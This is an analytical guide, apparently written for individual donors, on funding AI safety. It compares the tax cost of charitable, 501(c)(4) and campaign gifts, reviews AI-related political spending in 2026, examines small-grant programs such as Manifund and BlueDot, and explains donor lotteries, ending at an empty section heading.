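Because gifts to 501(c)(4) groups, political committees and candidates aren't deductible, they cost more than gifts of the same size to charity. Since the start of 2026, donors also get no federal deduction for the part of their charitable giving that falls below 0.5% of their income, and the highest rate of relief is 35%. For a donor who itemizes deductions:

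*cost of a gift to charity = gift − (gift − 0.5% of income) × rate of tax relief*

In the post's example, someone with an income of $5 million donates $1 million to charity, which costs them $658,750 after tax relief. If they gave the $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) instead, each dollar would need to do about 52% more good to make up for the lost deduction.

The difference is smaller for people with less money. Someone who earns $150,000, deducts donations at a 24% rate and gives $5,000 to charity saves $1,020 in tax. A 501(c)(4) would need to do only 26% more good per dollar to match the charity. Most Americans take the standard deduction, so they save little or nothing by choosing a charity. Small donors therefore give up less in tax savings than rich ones when they fund lobbying or elections.

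### Which gifts can a rich donor replace?

The restrictions apply to a foundation's money, not to its funders' personal spending. Good Ventures can't buy a campaign ad, but its funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, can do so with their own money. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) confirms that super PACs can accept unlimited contributions. One rich person can therefore close the funding gap at a super PAC or a 501(c)(4), so a large donor can offset a small gift there just as at a research group.

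Rich people can't take back money they have already given away, though. Shares that Anthropic employees have put into donor-advised funds can go to research groups but not to candidates. The new AI wealth may therefore increase charitable funding much more than political funding.

Direct gifts to candidates offer more protection. In the 2025–2026 cycle, each person could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 in total, because primaries and general elections count separately, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025). The FEC adjusts the cap for inflation in odd-numbered years, so it will probably be slightly higher for the 2028 races.

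Because each donor's gifts are capped, a campaign that wants $700,000 in direct gifts needs at least 100 donors, and a billionaire can be only one of them. If someone gives $3,500, a rich supporter who has already reached the cap can't give less as a result, and couldn't have replaced that $3,500 if the small donor hadn't given it. The offset fraction for direct funding by large donors is therefore close to zero.

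A direct gift to a campaign may still displace some other money. A super PAC may spend less on a candidate whose campaign is well funded, and a campaign that reaches its target may stop calling other donors. But super PAC money is a poor substitute for direct gifts. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that a campaign can use direct gifts, or "hard money", to hire staff, hold rallies and choose its own message. A super PAC has to guess what would help. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, said candidates want a fully funded campaign first and outside help second.

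The cap also limits how much one person can usefully give this way. Someone with $50,000 to give would have to split it among at least eight candidates, and might not find eight whose election would make much difference to AI policy.

### What happened in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI-related spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

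The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Sledge attributes $21.3 million to his primary, or 42% of what the two networks spent on all primaries. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives slightly higher figures for that race. The table combines Stan's figures for New York and South Carolina with White's (2026) figures for Colorado and Alabama, from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

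| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First spent about $15M for Bores, and Leading the Future over $8.1M against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent $4.8M for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama's 2nd District | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost the general election |

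Bores's defeat may have mattered less for AI policy than you would expect from the spending, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The value of a donation depends on how much better the preferred candidate would be than the opponent, not on everything the preferred candidate might achieve in office. Bores was better known for his work on AI, but nobody knows how differently the two would have voted.

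Employees of AI companies also gave directly to candidates. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer. The median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. OpenAI employees had made 162 donations worth more than $300,000. Staff at Coefficient Giving and Redwood Research also gave to Bores and to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety law SB 53.

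Bores had received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, about what 27 people could give at the $7,000 maximum. Public First spent about 80 times as much on him. Even if a dollar in the campaign's own account were worth three spent by a super PAC, the employees' gifts would be worth less than 4% of Public First's support.

Wiener's election to Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco is weak evidence that early gifts from Anthropic employees made a difference. He defeated Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Zhou and Gilman (2026), in *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*, found at least $18 million in spending behind him and $5 million behind her. The Anthropic employees had given him more than $110,000, only about 0.6% of his side's total, and he also had more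 experience and an earlier start than Chan.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) group connected to the Public First super PACs. Many journalists assumed the money was for elections, as in Bloomberg Law's headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

But Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections (Transformer, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). The company disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a law that stops government contractors from making political contributions. In July Anthropic gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and the group couldn't use them to influence any federal, state or local election.

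Education and campaigning can be hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran ads that praised a New Jersey congressman and asked viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Such an ad may not count as political activity under the tax rules because it doesn't tell people how to vote.

Anthropic's money can also let a group spend more of its other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) that has $10 million and must keep campaigning below half of its budget can spend just under $5 million on elections. If it had another $40 million and used that only for education, it could legally spend the whole $10 million on elections, because that would be 20% of the total. Public First Action may have stayed well below this limit, but its election work still needed money from donors other than Anthropic.

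Anthropic added $40 million to the education work of Public First's network and nothing to its campaigns. A donor who believed the early headlines might have thought the campaigns had plenty of money and given elsewhere. But a small gift for elections can pay for work that Anthropic's donations can't, whereas one for education is more likely to replace money the company would have given.

### Should donors move money from research to advocacy?

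*if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* reports that eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which it describes as the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4), spent $310,000. Research and training charities, meanwhile, received grants of tens of millions of dollars each. The author argues that technical research helps only if AI companies use it, and that competition will discourage them from using it unless the law requires it.

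The comparison exaggerates the gap. The companies' $105 million paid for lobbying on every issue they care about, including taxes and competition law. Lobbying is also only part of what advocacy groups do, and Anthropic later gave Public First Action alone about 130 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying. A reader pointed out that the post had missed several of Coefficient's AI policy grants, but most of those went to charities, so the omission isn't evidence that large funders pay for much lobbying.

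Other observers also think advocacy is short of money. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens wrote that AI policy and advocacy were much more neglected than technical research. According to *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, closed partly because of its own hiring mistakes and partly because funders set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy.

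Tax status may not be the main reason for the shortage. In a discussion of the post, one reader noted that advocacy groups such as Palisade and PauseAI US were also short of money, even though they are charities that foundations could fund. The reader thought large funders disliked advocacy about extinction risk. If so, a donor should look for advocacy groups that large funders avoid, whether or not those groups are 501(c)(4)s. A change in the funders' political preferences could also end the shortage, even if the law stayed the same.

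Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political giving, wrote in a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed about five times as effective as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. He offered to discuss these opportunities with people who could give at least $20,000, so his estimate may not apply to candidates a $500 donor finds alone. He believed AIPN, one of the 501(c)(4)s he liked, already had funding for most of 2026. Another, ControlAI, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

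The evidence that lobbying works is suggestive at best. According to the post, Nvidia increased its lobbying sevenfold in 2025, to $4.95 million, and the government then relaxed limits on selling its chips to China. But Nvidia is one of the world's most valuable companies and has other ways to influence a president. The side with more money also doesn't always win. California and New York passed AI safety laws despite heavy industry lobbying.

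Claims about elections need the same caution. Fairshake, a super PAC network for the cryptocurrency industry, reported that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its 2026 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called 12 competitive races with crypto or AI money, and the side with that money had lost nine.

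These losses don't prove that the money had no effect, because super PACs may spend the most when their candidates are at risk of losing. A national swing to the Democrats probably also defeated many of the Republicans the super PACs backed. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how the same candidates would have done with less money.

A donor can still work out how much a victory would have to be worth. Suppose another $1 million for a campaign raises its chance of winning by two percentage points. A $3,500 gift then has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of changing the result. It does more good than a gift to a good research group only if the victory is worth more than $50 million given to groups like that. If the extra $1 million adds only half a point, the victory has to be worth more than $200 million. A donor might believe a victory is worth that much if the legislator would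 write the main national law on AI, but not if the legislator would only add a reliable vote.

### Backlash, partisanship and privacy

Political money can also hurt the cause it supports. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Bores's opponents used Public First's support to accuse him of serving billionaires. Leading the Future's attacks on Bores encouraged other wealthy people to spend millions supporting him. Direct gifts from individuals seem to attract less hostility, but gifts from dozens of people at one AI company could still become an issue.

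If AI safety became one party's cause, the other party might oppose it. White (2026) reports in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that by election day, AI super PACs had spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. Nearly half of the Democratic figure probably comes from the fight over Bores, in which each side was helping one Democrat against another, so the partisan imbalance is smaller than it looks. Public First runs a super PAC for each party to avoid taking sides.

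Political spending can backfire, as it did for the crypto industry. The industry spent heavily to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. As his party prepared to take control of both houses of Congress, the industry's lobbyists were meeting "a wall of resentment" from Democrats, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026). A $3,500 gift won't cause that much anger by itself, but small donors in AI safety tend to choose the same few candidates, so their combined gifts might.

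Campaign gifts are also public. The FEC publishes donors' names and employers once their gifts total $200, which is how Transformer could count donations by Anthropic employees. Someone who hopes to work for a government agency or a nonpartisan policy group may not want a permanent record of helping one party. Gifts to 501(c)(4) groups suit these donors better because they are usually private, although a rich donor could replace those gifts more easily than campaign gifts.

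For now, timing also favors giving to advocacy groups over candidates. The newly elected Congress will start work on new bills in January 2027, and a gift to a lobbying group can affect those bills. The next regular congressional elections are not until November 2028. Early money can help a candidate prepare, but a donor who waits will know more about who is running.

### Outside the United States

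Only US citizens and permanent residents can give to American candidates and PACs. People elsewhere can support a 501(c)(4)'s work on legislation, as long as the money doesn't go towards elections.

UK charities can campaign for legal changes that further their purposes, but they can't support a party or candidate. British election law has traditionally relied more on limiting what parties and candidates spend than on limiting what each eligible donor gives, so one rich person can replace many small donors. EU countries set their own rules. France limits a person's gifts to candidates to €4,600 per election, while Germany has no such cap, so small donors to German campaigns lack the protection against much larger gifts that French and American donors have.

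## Can individual donors find good small grants that large funders miss?

The law bars foundations from funding election campaigns but not from making small research grants, such as $10,000 for six weeks of a researcher's work. Foundations often pass over grants this small because reviewing them takes too much staff time. Other donors can fund these projects instead, but they have to find them and judge them well.

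### What it costs to review a small grant

Grantmakers have to read the proposal, talk to the applicant, check references and arrange payment whether a grant is for $20,000 or $2 million. Suppose this takes 15 hours for the small grant and 20 for the large one, and an hour of staff time costs $100. The staff time would then cost $1,500 for the small grant, or 7.5% of its value, and $2,000 for the large one, or 0.1%.

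| Grant | Cost of review | Cost per dollar granted | Dollars granted per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,500 | 7.5 cents | about $1,300 |
| $2 million | $2,000 | 0.1 cents | $100,000 |

A rich foundation can afford to spend 7.5 cents per dollar on evaluating a grant, but it can't easily spare the staff time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, or about $16,000 per working hour. In the 15 hours spent on a $20,000 grant, the grantmaker could have moved $240,000. If money left ungranted did no good, the small grant would have to do 12 times as much good per dollar as the grantmaker's usual grants to match them. If the leftover money later did half as much good as usual, the small grant would still have to do 6.5 times as much good per dollar.

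Reviewing unsuccessful applications takes time too. The grantmaking.ai round received almost 18 applications for each one it funded. If a first look took 20 minutes, reviewers would have spent about six hours per funded application on first looks alone. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports a similar ratio, with 42 grants from 654 applications.

Shorter application forms make small grants more practical. *Effective Altruism Grants project update* describes an early program whose organizers decided that multi-page proposals would be too much work for applicants and reviewers, given such small sums. The organizers acknowledged that this hurt projects that are hard to explain briefly.

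For individual donors too, research time is harder to justify when the grant is small. If someone values their spare time at $50 an hour, 15 hours of research is worth $750. That is less than 4% of a $20,000 grant but 37.5% of a $2,000 one. A donor with $2,000 therefore needs to already know most of what matters about a project.

### What an individual may already know

Some people do know a project unusually well. Manifund gives selected people, called regrantors, a budget for grants they choose themselves. In October 2023 one of them, Joel Becker, heard that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, wasn't sure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. A funder waiting for a confident proposal could easily have missed Long. Becker gave him $7,200 to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Manifund reports that Long founded Eleos AI a year later,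 and that it has since raised over $2 million and tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for signs relevant to the model's welfare.

Individuals also don't need a committee's approval. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a system in which one person investigates a proposal and scores it from −5 to +5, other managers can add scores, and the average has to pass a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. If one manager gives a project +5 and two others give it +1, the average is 2.3 and the fund turns it down. The enthusiast could still fund it with their own money. This is an advantage if the enthusiast knows something the others don't, but it also removes a safeguard against the unilateralist's curse.

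Individual donors used to have a clearer advantage in speed. Coefficient Giving now usually needs only one person besides the investigator to approve a grant, and it approved $10 million for an institute 12 days after the first conversation. The institute's founder had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so an unknown applicant shouldn't expect such a fast decision. But someone who wants a few thousand dollars can now apply to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, which offers up to $20,000, with a 15-minute application and a decision in about five days.

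A good small project can also reach its funding goal quickly once other people notice it. In 2024 the researcher Gavin Leech asked for $8,000 to $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* recounts that two regrantors soon gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after a staff member saw the proposal in a public post, and other donors gave $12,000. The first donations made sure the survey happened, but the total exceeded Leech's highest request by $9,000, and he put the excess towards the next year's edition.

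### Timaeus and its $143,000

Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, a group that studies how structures form inside AI models during training. In August 2023 it was a planned six-month project led by Jesse Hoogland. Four regrantors gave it $143,000, its first research funding.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | Manifund regrantors give $143,000 |
| Autumn 2023 | Timaeus launches, and SFF gives $455,000 |
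| 2025 | Coefficient makes grants of $2 million and $1.5 million |
| June 2026 | Timaeus announces that it is merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organization, which gets $160 million from Coefficient |

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the first grant as if it were a startup investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of the Resolution grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

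The $7.6 million figure is too high even if one accepts the method behind it. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that only $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the guaranteed part reduces the $7.6 million to about $5.1 million. Early investors' stakes also shrink when a company sells more shares. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of the three following years, the first investors would have kept about half of their original stake, worth about $2.6 million. That is still 18 times what the regrantors gave, but only half of what the whole program cost.

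A bigger problem is that the $160 million is a grant, not a profit. It is what Coefficient is willing to spend on Resolution, and nobody knows yet what the research will achieve.

The return also doesn't measure how much difference the grant made. Hoogland said that the money let his team start months earlier, and that public support from respected researchers helped significantly to win later grants. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding anyway. So the grant gave Timaeus a head start of several months and raised the chance that it would exist at all. If it raised that chance by 10 percentage points, the expected gain on the $2.6 million stake is $260,000, nearly twice the grant's cost. If it raised it by 3 points, the expected gain is $78,000, and the grant was worthwhile only if the head start made up the difference. Without Timaeus,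 Coefficient might also have found other good researchers to fund with the same money.

The case does show how private knowledge can help. One of the four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says that two of the others added money because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement. The decision therefore rested heavily on one person's knowledge. That is also a reason for caution, since mentors tend to like their former students.

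Hubinger was granting someone else's money, however. An anonymous donor had given $1.5 million for that year's program, and Manifund divided it among 14 regrantors. The donor relied on them to look for projects such as Timaeus.

### How many similar grants came to nothing?

By July 2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. In its 2026 fundraising appeal, Manifund described six successes, including Timaeus and Long's research. The six had received about $740,000, or 15% of the total. One of them was Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but Manifund was less excited about this case because Apollo already had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

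Manifund doesn't appear to have published a count of failures. Some of the other 195 projects probably did useful work without becoming well known, and many are too recent to judge. EA Funds, which makes similar grants, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to do enough good to justify the rest.

If 3% of projects succeed on the scale of these six, someone who funds ten projects of the same quality has about a 26% chance of backing at least one such success. Most donors who make one small grant a year would go a decade without one, even if their judgment was as good as the regrantors'. They would also struggle to learn from their results, because even a good donor should usually expect no success of that size in ten grants.

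An earlier round of small grants gives some evidence that winners are hard to recognize in advance. In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Austin Chen judged that three projects had produced almost all of the round's value. One of the three had looked to him like a scam, and another had seemed too geeky to succeed. He thought the people who chose the projects, himself included, were "not very" good at picking winners. A donor could still have an advantage like Hubinger's, which came from working with the applicant.

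The result of a grant can be hard to judge even years later. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a grant to change how Seattle votes. The proposal failed, but its opponents had put forward a rival reform to distract from it, and that reform passed. Scott Alexander, who runs the grants, couldn't say whether to call that a success.

### Who makes small grants now?

When Hubinger backed Timaeus, few funders offered quick, small grants for AI safety. Several programs now compete to make them.

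| Program | Typical grants | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Up to $20,000 for small projects, up to $200,000 for career changes and new groups | 1,276 grants worth $9.15M by November 1, 2026 |
| SFF Speculation Grants | Urgent needs between SFF's main rounds | About 40 people with a combined budget of about $20M |
| grantmaking.ai | $5,000 to $50,000 | 33 of 581 applications funded, $1M in total |
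| Manifund | Anything up to $500,000 | About 167 projects and $7.05M from January to October 2026 |
| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | About $1M to start with |

BlueDot has grown fastest. Before 2026, it had made only 27 grants, worth $12,012. Earlier this year it raised the limit for a single rapid grant to $10,000 (*We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*), and it has since doubled that limit. By late November it had made 1,473 grants worth $11.9 million, according to the totals in its *Grants*. Those totals include a program for new organizations that the figure in the table leaves out. In September, Coefficient transferred its program for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. So the largest funder still pays for many small grants, but another organization reviews them.

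SFF rewards people for finding good grants early. Each of its "Speculators" typically has $400,000 to give, and can in principle approve a grant within a week. Evaluators in SFF's next main round then judge the grant, and their verdict determines how much SFF adds back to the Speculator's budget. In an example from SFF (2025), a Speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant that the evaluators like, and ends up with a budget of $249,000. The system gives more money to people who know things that a large funder doesn't, which is the advantage an individual donor hopes to have.

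Even a donation to a small project may therefore now replace money that another funder would have given. If BlueDot would have paid for a $3,000 experiment, a donor who pays first leaves BlueDot with $3,000 more to spend, some of which came from Coefficient. The donor could instead ask the researcher to apply to BlueDot and promise to pay if BlueDot says no. This takes about a week, but a refusal would be some evidence against the project.

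Individual donors still have some room to fund small projects. Grantmaking.ai left 58 endorsed projects without money, and funding them all at an average of about $30,000 per grant would have cost less than $1.8 million. Lightcone Commons later imported applications from grantmaking.ai, so some of these projects may have received money since.

Other gaps come from the programs' rules. BlueDot is more likely to fund people who have taken its courses or are active in the field. It can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China, which have many AI researchers. A donor who knows a good student in Bangalore may be able to fund someone BlueDot can't, but would need to check which legal restrictions apply to their own donation.

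### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. It had already shrunk from $5–6 million a year until 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025. BlueDot made more than 820 grants in ten months, though most were much smaller.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed partly because other programs had grown. Its managers had started when few others funded AI safety, but by 2026 several funders were making large numbers of grants for research, policy work and training. Most of the managers also had other jobs and thought they could do more good elsewhere. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons.

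The closing announcement gives a third reason that matters more to individual donors. Some of the grants its writer was most excited about went to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that ran the fund. The writer had begun to choose grants partly to suit the charity's needs. Individual donors can support such work without exposing a charity to those risks, although they give up some of the help a charity provides.

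The managers thought the fund's record mainly reflected their own judgment, so they didn't pass on its name. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a different team led by a full-time grantmaker, Lowe Lundin. The old fund had roughly $3.7 million left and gave about $0.9 million of it to the new one as a seed grant. The old managers kept control of most of the rest, to spend mainly through Lightcone Commons.

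### Giving directly, through a regrantor or through a fund

The new fund's managers argue that most people should not choose small grants themselves. EA Funds says that donors without good contacts mostly see organizations with communications staff and established networks, so they tend to support the projects that are easiest to find, which are often those that least need more money. EA Funds makes an exception for well-connected donors who know the field.

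EA Funds was asking for donations when it wrote this, but its argument fits what happened to Timaeus and Long, whose supporters knew them or their work. The argument is weaker for projects on Manifund and grantmaking.ai, where anyone can read proposals from unknown applicants. Professional grantmakers can read the same proposals, so if a donor finds a project there that still lacks money, the grantmakers may have already decided not to fund it.

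Paying a researcher directly also has drawbacks. US donors can't deduct a gift to an individual. If they give one person more than $19,000 in 2026, they generally have to file a gift tax return, though few will owe any tax. The recipient may owe income tax if the money pays for work. The donor must also confirm who the person is, find out whether sanctions apply and check how the money was used. BlueDot spreads this work over more than a thousand grants. It runs checks before paying, requires its approval for any major change of plan and asks for a report within 60 days of the end of a project. A solo donor would have to set up a similar process for a single grant or go without one.

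Giving through a charity such as Manifund avoids some of these problems. Manifund handles the payment and asks donors to its regranting program to add 5% for its own costs, or $250 on a $5,000 gift. The donor from the earlier tax example, who itemizes deductions, would save $1,020 by giving to a charity and come out $770 ahead. Someone who takes the standard deduction would pay the $250 mainly for convenience. The charity must keep the final say over the grant, so a donor can recommend a recipient but can't insist on one.

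A donor who doesn't know any promising applicants can give to a regrantor who does. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do better than a professional's last $100,000. That is plausible for someone who has worked in a field for years and knows a few excellent people without funding, but less so once they have funded those people. Regrantors also don't always look for obscure projects. In Manifund's 2025 regranting cycle, about three-quarters of the 146 grants were for roughly $10,000 or less. But the largest total, $365,000 from five regrantors, went to Forethought, which had a public fundraiser that donors could have found themselves. Another regrantor gave $25,000 to Lightcone, though he noted that it wasn't the kind of work he had meant to fund.

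Regrantors publish most of their grants and often their reasons, so a donor can read a few years of them and choose someone whose judgment they trust. The Transformative AI Fund has no such public record yet. As of November 1, none of its grants had appeared in its public database, though it had promised a first quarterly report before the end of the year. Anyone who donates now has to rely on their confidence in Lundin and his plans.

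Independent advice won't arrive in time for December's giving. Giving What We Can says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that both funds it relied on in this area are closing, and that its old assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't apply to the replacement. It approached eight possible evaluators and funds in 2026, but only one, which works on nuclear weapons policy, was ready for assessment. It plans to assess the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. Until those results are in, it will hold at least part of the money donors have given to its own catastrophic risk fund since October.

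## Can a donor lottery make serious research worthwhile for a small donor?

Someone with $5,000 who knows no promising applicants could enter a donor lottery instead of relying on a fund or a regrantor. Donors pay into a common pot, and a random draw picks one of them to recommend where all of it goes. According to Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*, each donor's chance of winning is proportional to what they put in.

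A $5,000 entry in a $100,000 pot has a 5% chance of winning, so the donor still directs $5,000 on average. But the lottery changes how much research is worth doing. Suppose 100 hours of research would make the donor's grants 20% more valuable, and the donor values their time at $50 an hour. The research would take $5,000 worth of time and add $1,000 of value to a $5,000 donation or $20,000 to a $100,000 one, so it is worthwhile only if the donor wins.

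| | Research first, then give $5,000 | Enter the lottery and research only after winning |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours of research | 100 | 5 |
| Average cost of that time | $5,000 | $250 |
| Average gain from better grants | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The research is worth doing for a $100,000 pot if it improves the grants by more than 5%, but for a $5,000 gift it would have to double the value of the money.

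### The guarantor and the legal form

If twenty people are expected to put in $5,000 each and only twelve do, the pot is $60,000 instead of $100,000. Most donor lotteries have therefore had a guarantor, who promises to make up the rest of a fixed pot. Here the guarantor would cover $40,000 and hold 40% of the tickets. If one of those tickets were drawn, no donor would win, and the guarantor's money would usually go towards later lotteries.

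With a guarantor, an entrant needn't worry about what the other entrants would fund, because entering doesn't change the others' chances of winning. The entrant is in effect trading with the guarantor, who receives $5,000 and takes on a 5% chance of having to pay out $100,000.

Without a guarantor, the entrants trade with each other, but the trade is still even on average. If ten people put in $10,000 each, each has a 90% chance of losing control of $10,000 and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of the others' money. A donor has reason to worry only if the others might fund something harmful and would do more harm per dollar with a larger sum.

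Entrants give their money to a charity, which makes the final grants, so the winner can't keep the money. In the first lottery, the charity was Vanguard Charitable, where the organizer had a donor-advised fund. US donors who itemize can deduct an entry like any other charitable gift. The charity has no legal duty to follow the winner's recommendation, so entrants depend on the organizer's reputation. The pot can't go to political candidates.

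### Shulman's argument for matching a large funder

Carl Shulman suggested in 2014 that small donors with a good use for a large sum could gamble in Las Vegas or on financial markets. But casinos and state lotteries keep part of what people bet. *Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016) describes a cheaper trade. One donor plans to give $500,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, while another has $1,000 but thinks the best option needs at least $100,000. The smaller donor gives the $1,000 to the malaria charity. In return, the larger donor draws a random number and, with a 1 in 100 chance, must give $100,000 to the smaller donor's choice.

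That December, Shulman argued that small donors should plan to do at least as much good per dollar as a very large funder does with its last dollar. He disputed the view that they must accept doing less than Open Philanthropy with its professional staff. To match Open Philanthropy, they could give to a group it already supported and ask Open Philanthropy to cut its own grant by the same amount. Their gift would then do as much good as the money Open Philanthropy had freed for other uses.

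Small donors could use lotteries to reach whatever budget works best. Shulman put this between $100,000 and $100 million, far below the roughly $10 billion Good Ventures then had. A donor with that budget has less reputation to lose than a giant foundation and can spend more time on each dollar. He suggested that small donors aim for $50,000 to $500,000 and decide after winning whether to enter a larger lottery.

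The point about time is stronger now than in 2016. Shulman estimated then that Open Philanthropy was granting well over $1,000 per hour of staff time, about the same as a lottery winner who spends 100 hours on $100,000. A new AI grantmaker at Coefficient is expected to grant about $16,000 an hour. The winner can spend about 16 times as long on each dollar, although they usually start with much less knowledge and fewer contacts.

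Shulman's best example was a donor-advised fund run since 2012 by Nick Beckstead and an anonymous donor. It supported 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, before Open Philanthropy was funding these areas. Beckstead later helped choose Open Philanthropy's grants too, and by 2016 he found it harder to spot opportunities as promising and neglected as the early ones. The example is therefore at least as much evidence for the value of giving early as for the value of being a medium-sized donor.

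Shulman's way of matching a large funder is also harder to use in AI safety than it looks, because Coefficient's staff are unlikely to adjust a grant when someone with $5,000 asks, and they may not spend the freed money in time.

### The lotteries so far

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, ran the first lottery with Shulman in January 2017. He had planned a $100,000 pot and a 1% fee for the risk he would take as guarantor. According to *Donor lottery details*, he instead set the pot at $45,650, the total the 18 entrants had contributed. This guaranteed that one of them would win and left Christiano with no risk, so he dropped the fee. The winner could still take a double-or-nothing bet to get up to $100,000. To choose the winner, he used a random number that a US government agency publishes every minute.

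The Centre for Effective Altruism and later Giving What We Can took over the lotteries. They held 16 more draws between 2018 and 2025, with pots from $20,000 to $2 million. These are the ones with the best-documented winners:

| Draw | Pot | Winner | Known grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $45,650 | Timothy Telleen-Lawton | $25,000 to a Czech effective altruism group and $23,500 to Epidemic Forecasting |
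| January 2018 | $100,000 | Adam Gleave | Split between ALLFED, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, AI Impacts and Wild Animal Suffering Research |
| January 2019 | $500,000 | Ross Rheingans-Yoo | $366,400 by November 2020, to four groups working on COVID-19 and one on farm animals |
| January 2020 | $500,000 | Beth Barnes | About $40,000 by November 2020, for a year of AI safety research |
| January 2021 | $500,000 | Patrick Brinich-Langlois | No published report by February 2025 |
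| January 2022 | $500,000 | Lorenzo Buonanno | No published report by February 2025 |

The 16 pots add up to $7.42 million, but Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) puts total winnings at $4.7 million. The other $2.7 million or so was presumably in pots that no donor won.

The grants in the table total about $555,000, or 12% of the money winners could give away. Only the $40,000 from Barnes went entirely to AI safety. AI Impacts, which studies how advanced AI might develop, got part of Gleave's pot, and the Czech group later helped organize a summer school and a research program on AI safety. For most of the remaining 88%, nobody has published enough to show how much went to AI safety.

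The largest lottery pot fell from $2 million in January 2023 to $100,000 a year later. The organizers wrote in *The 2023 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* that they wanted more guarantors so the pot could grow again. Twenty-one donors put about $109,000 towards a $200,000 pot in the last draw, in January 2025, and an anonymous donor won.

Giving What We Can then retired the lottery to focus on its giving pledge. It offered its software to any organization willing to take over the lottery and held early talks with EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism. No successor appears to be open in December 2026.

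Friends can still run a small lottery on trust. They agree in advance on a public random number that will pick the winner, and then each sends their own donation wherever the winner recommends. Without a guarantor or a shared account, though, a loser could back out.

### What winners did with their time

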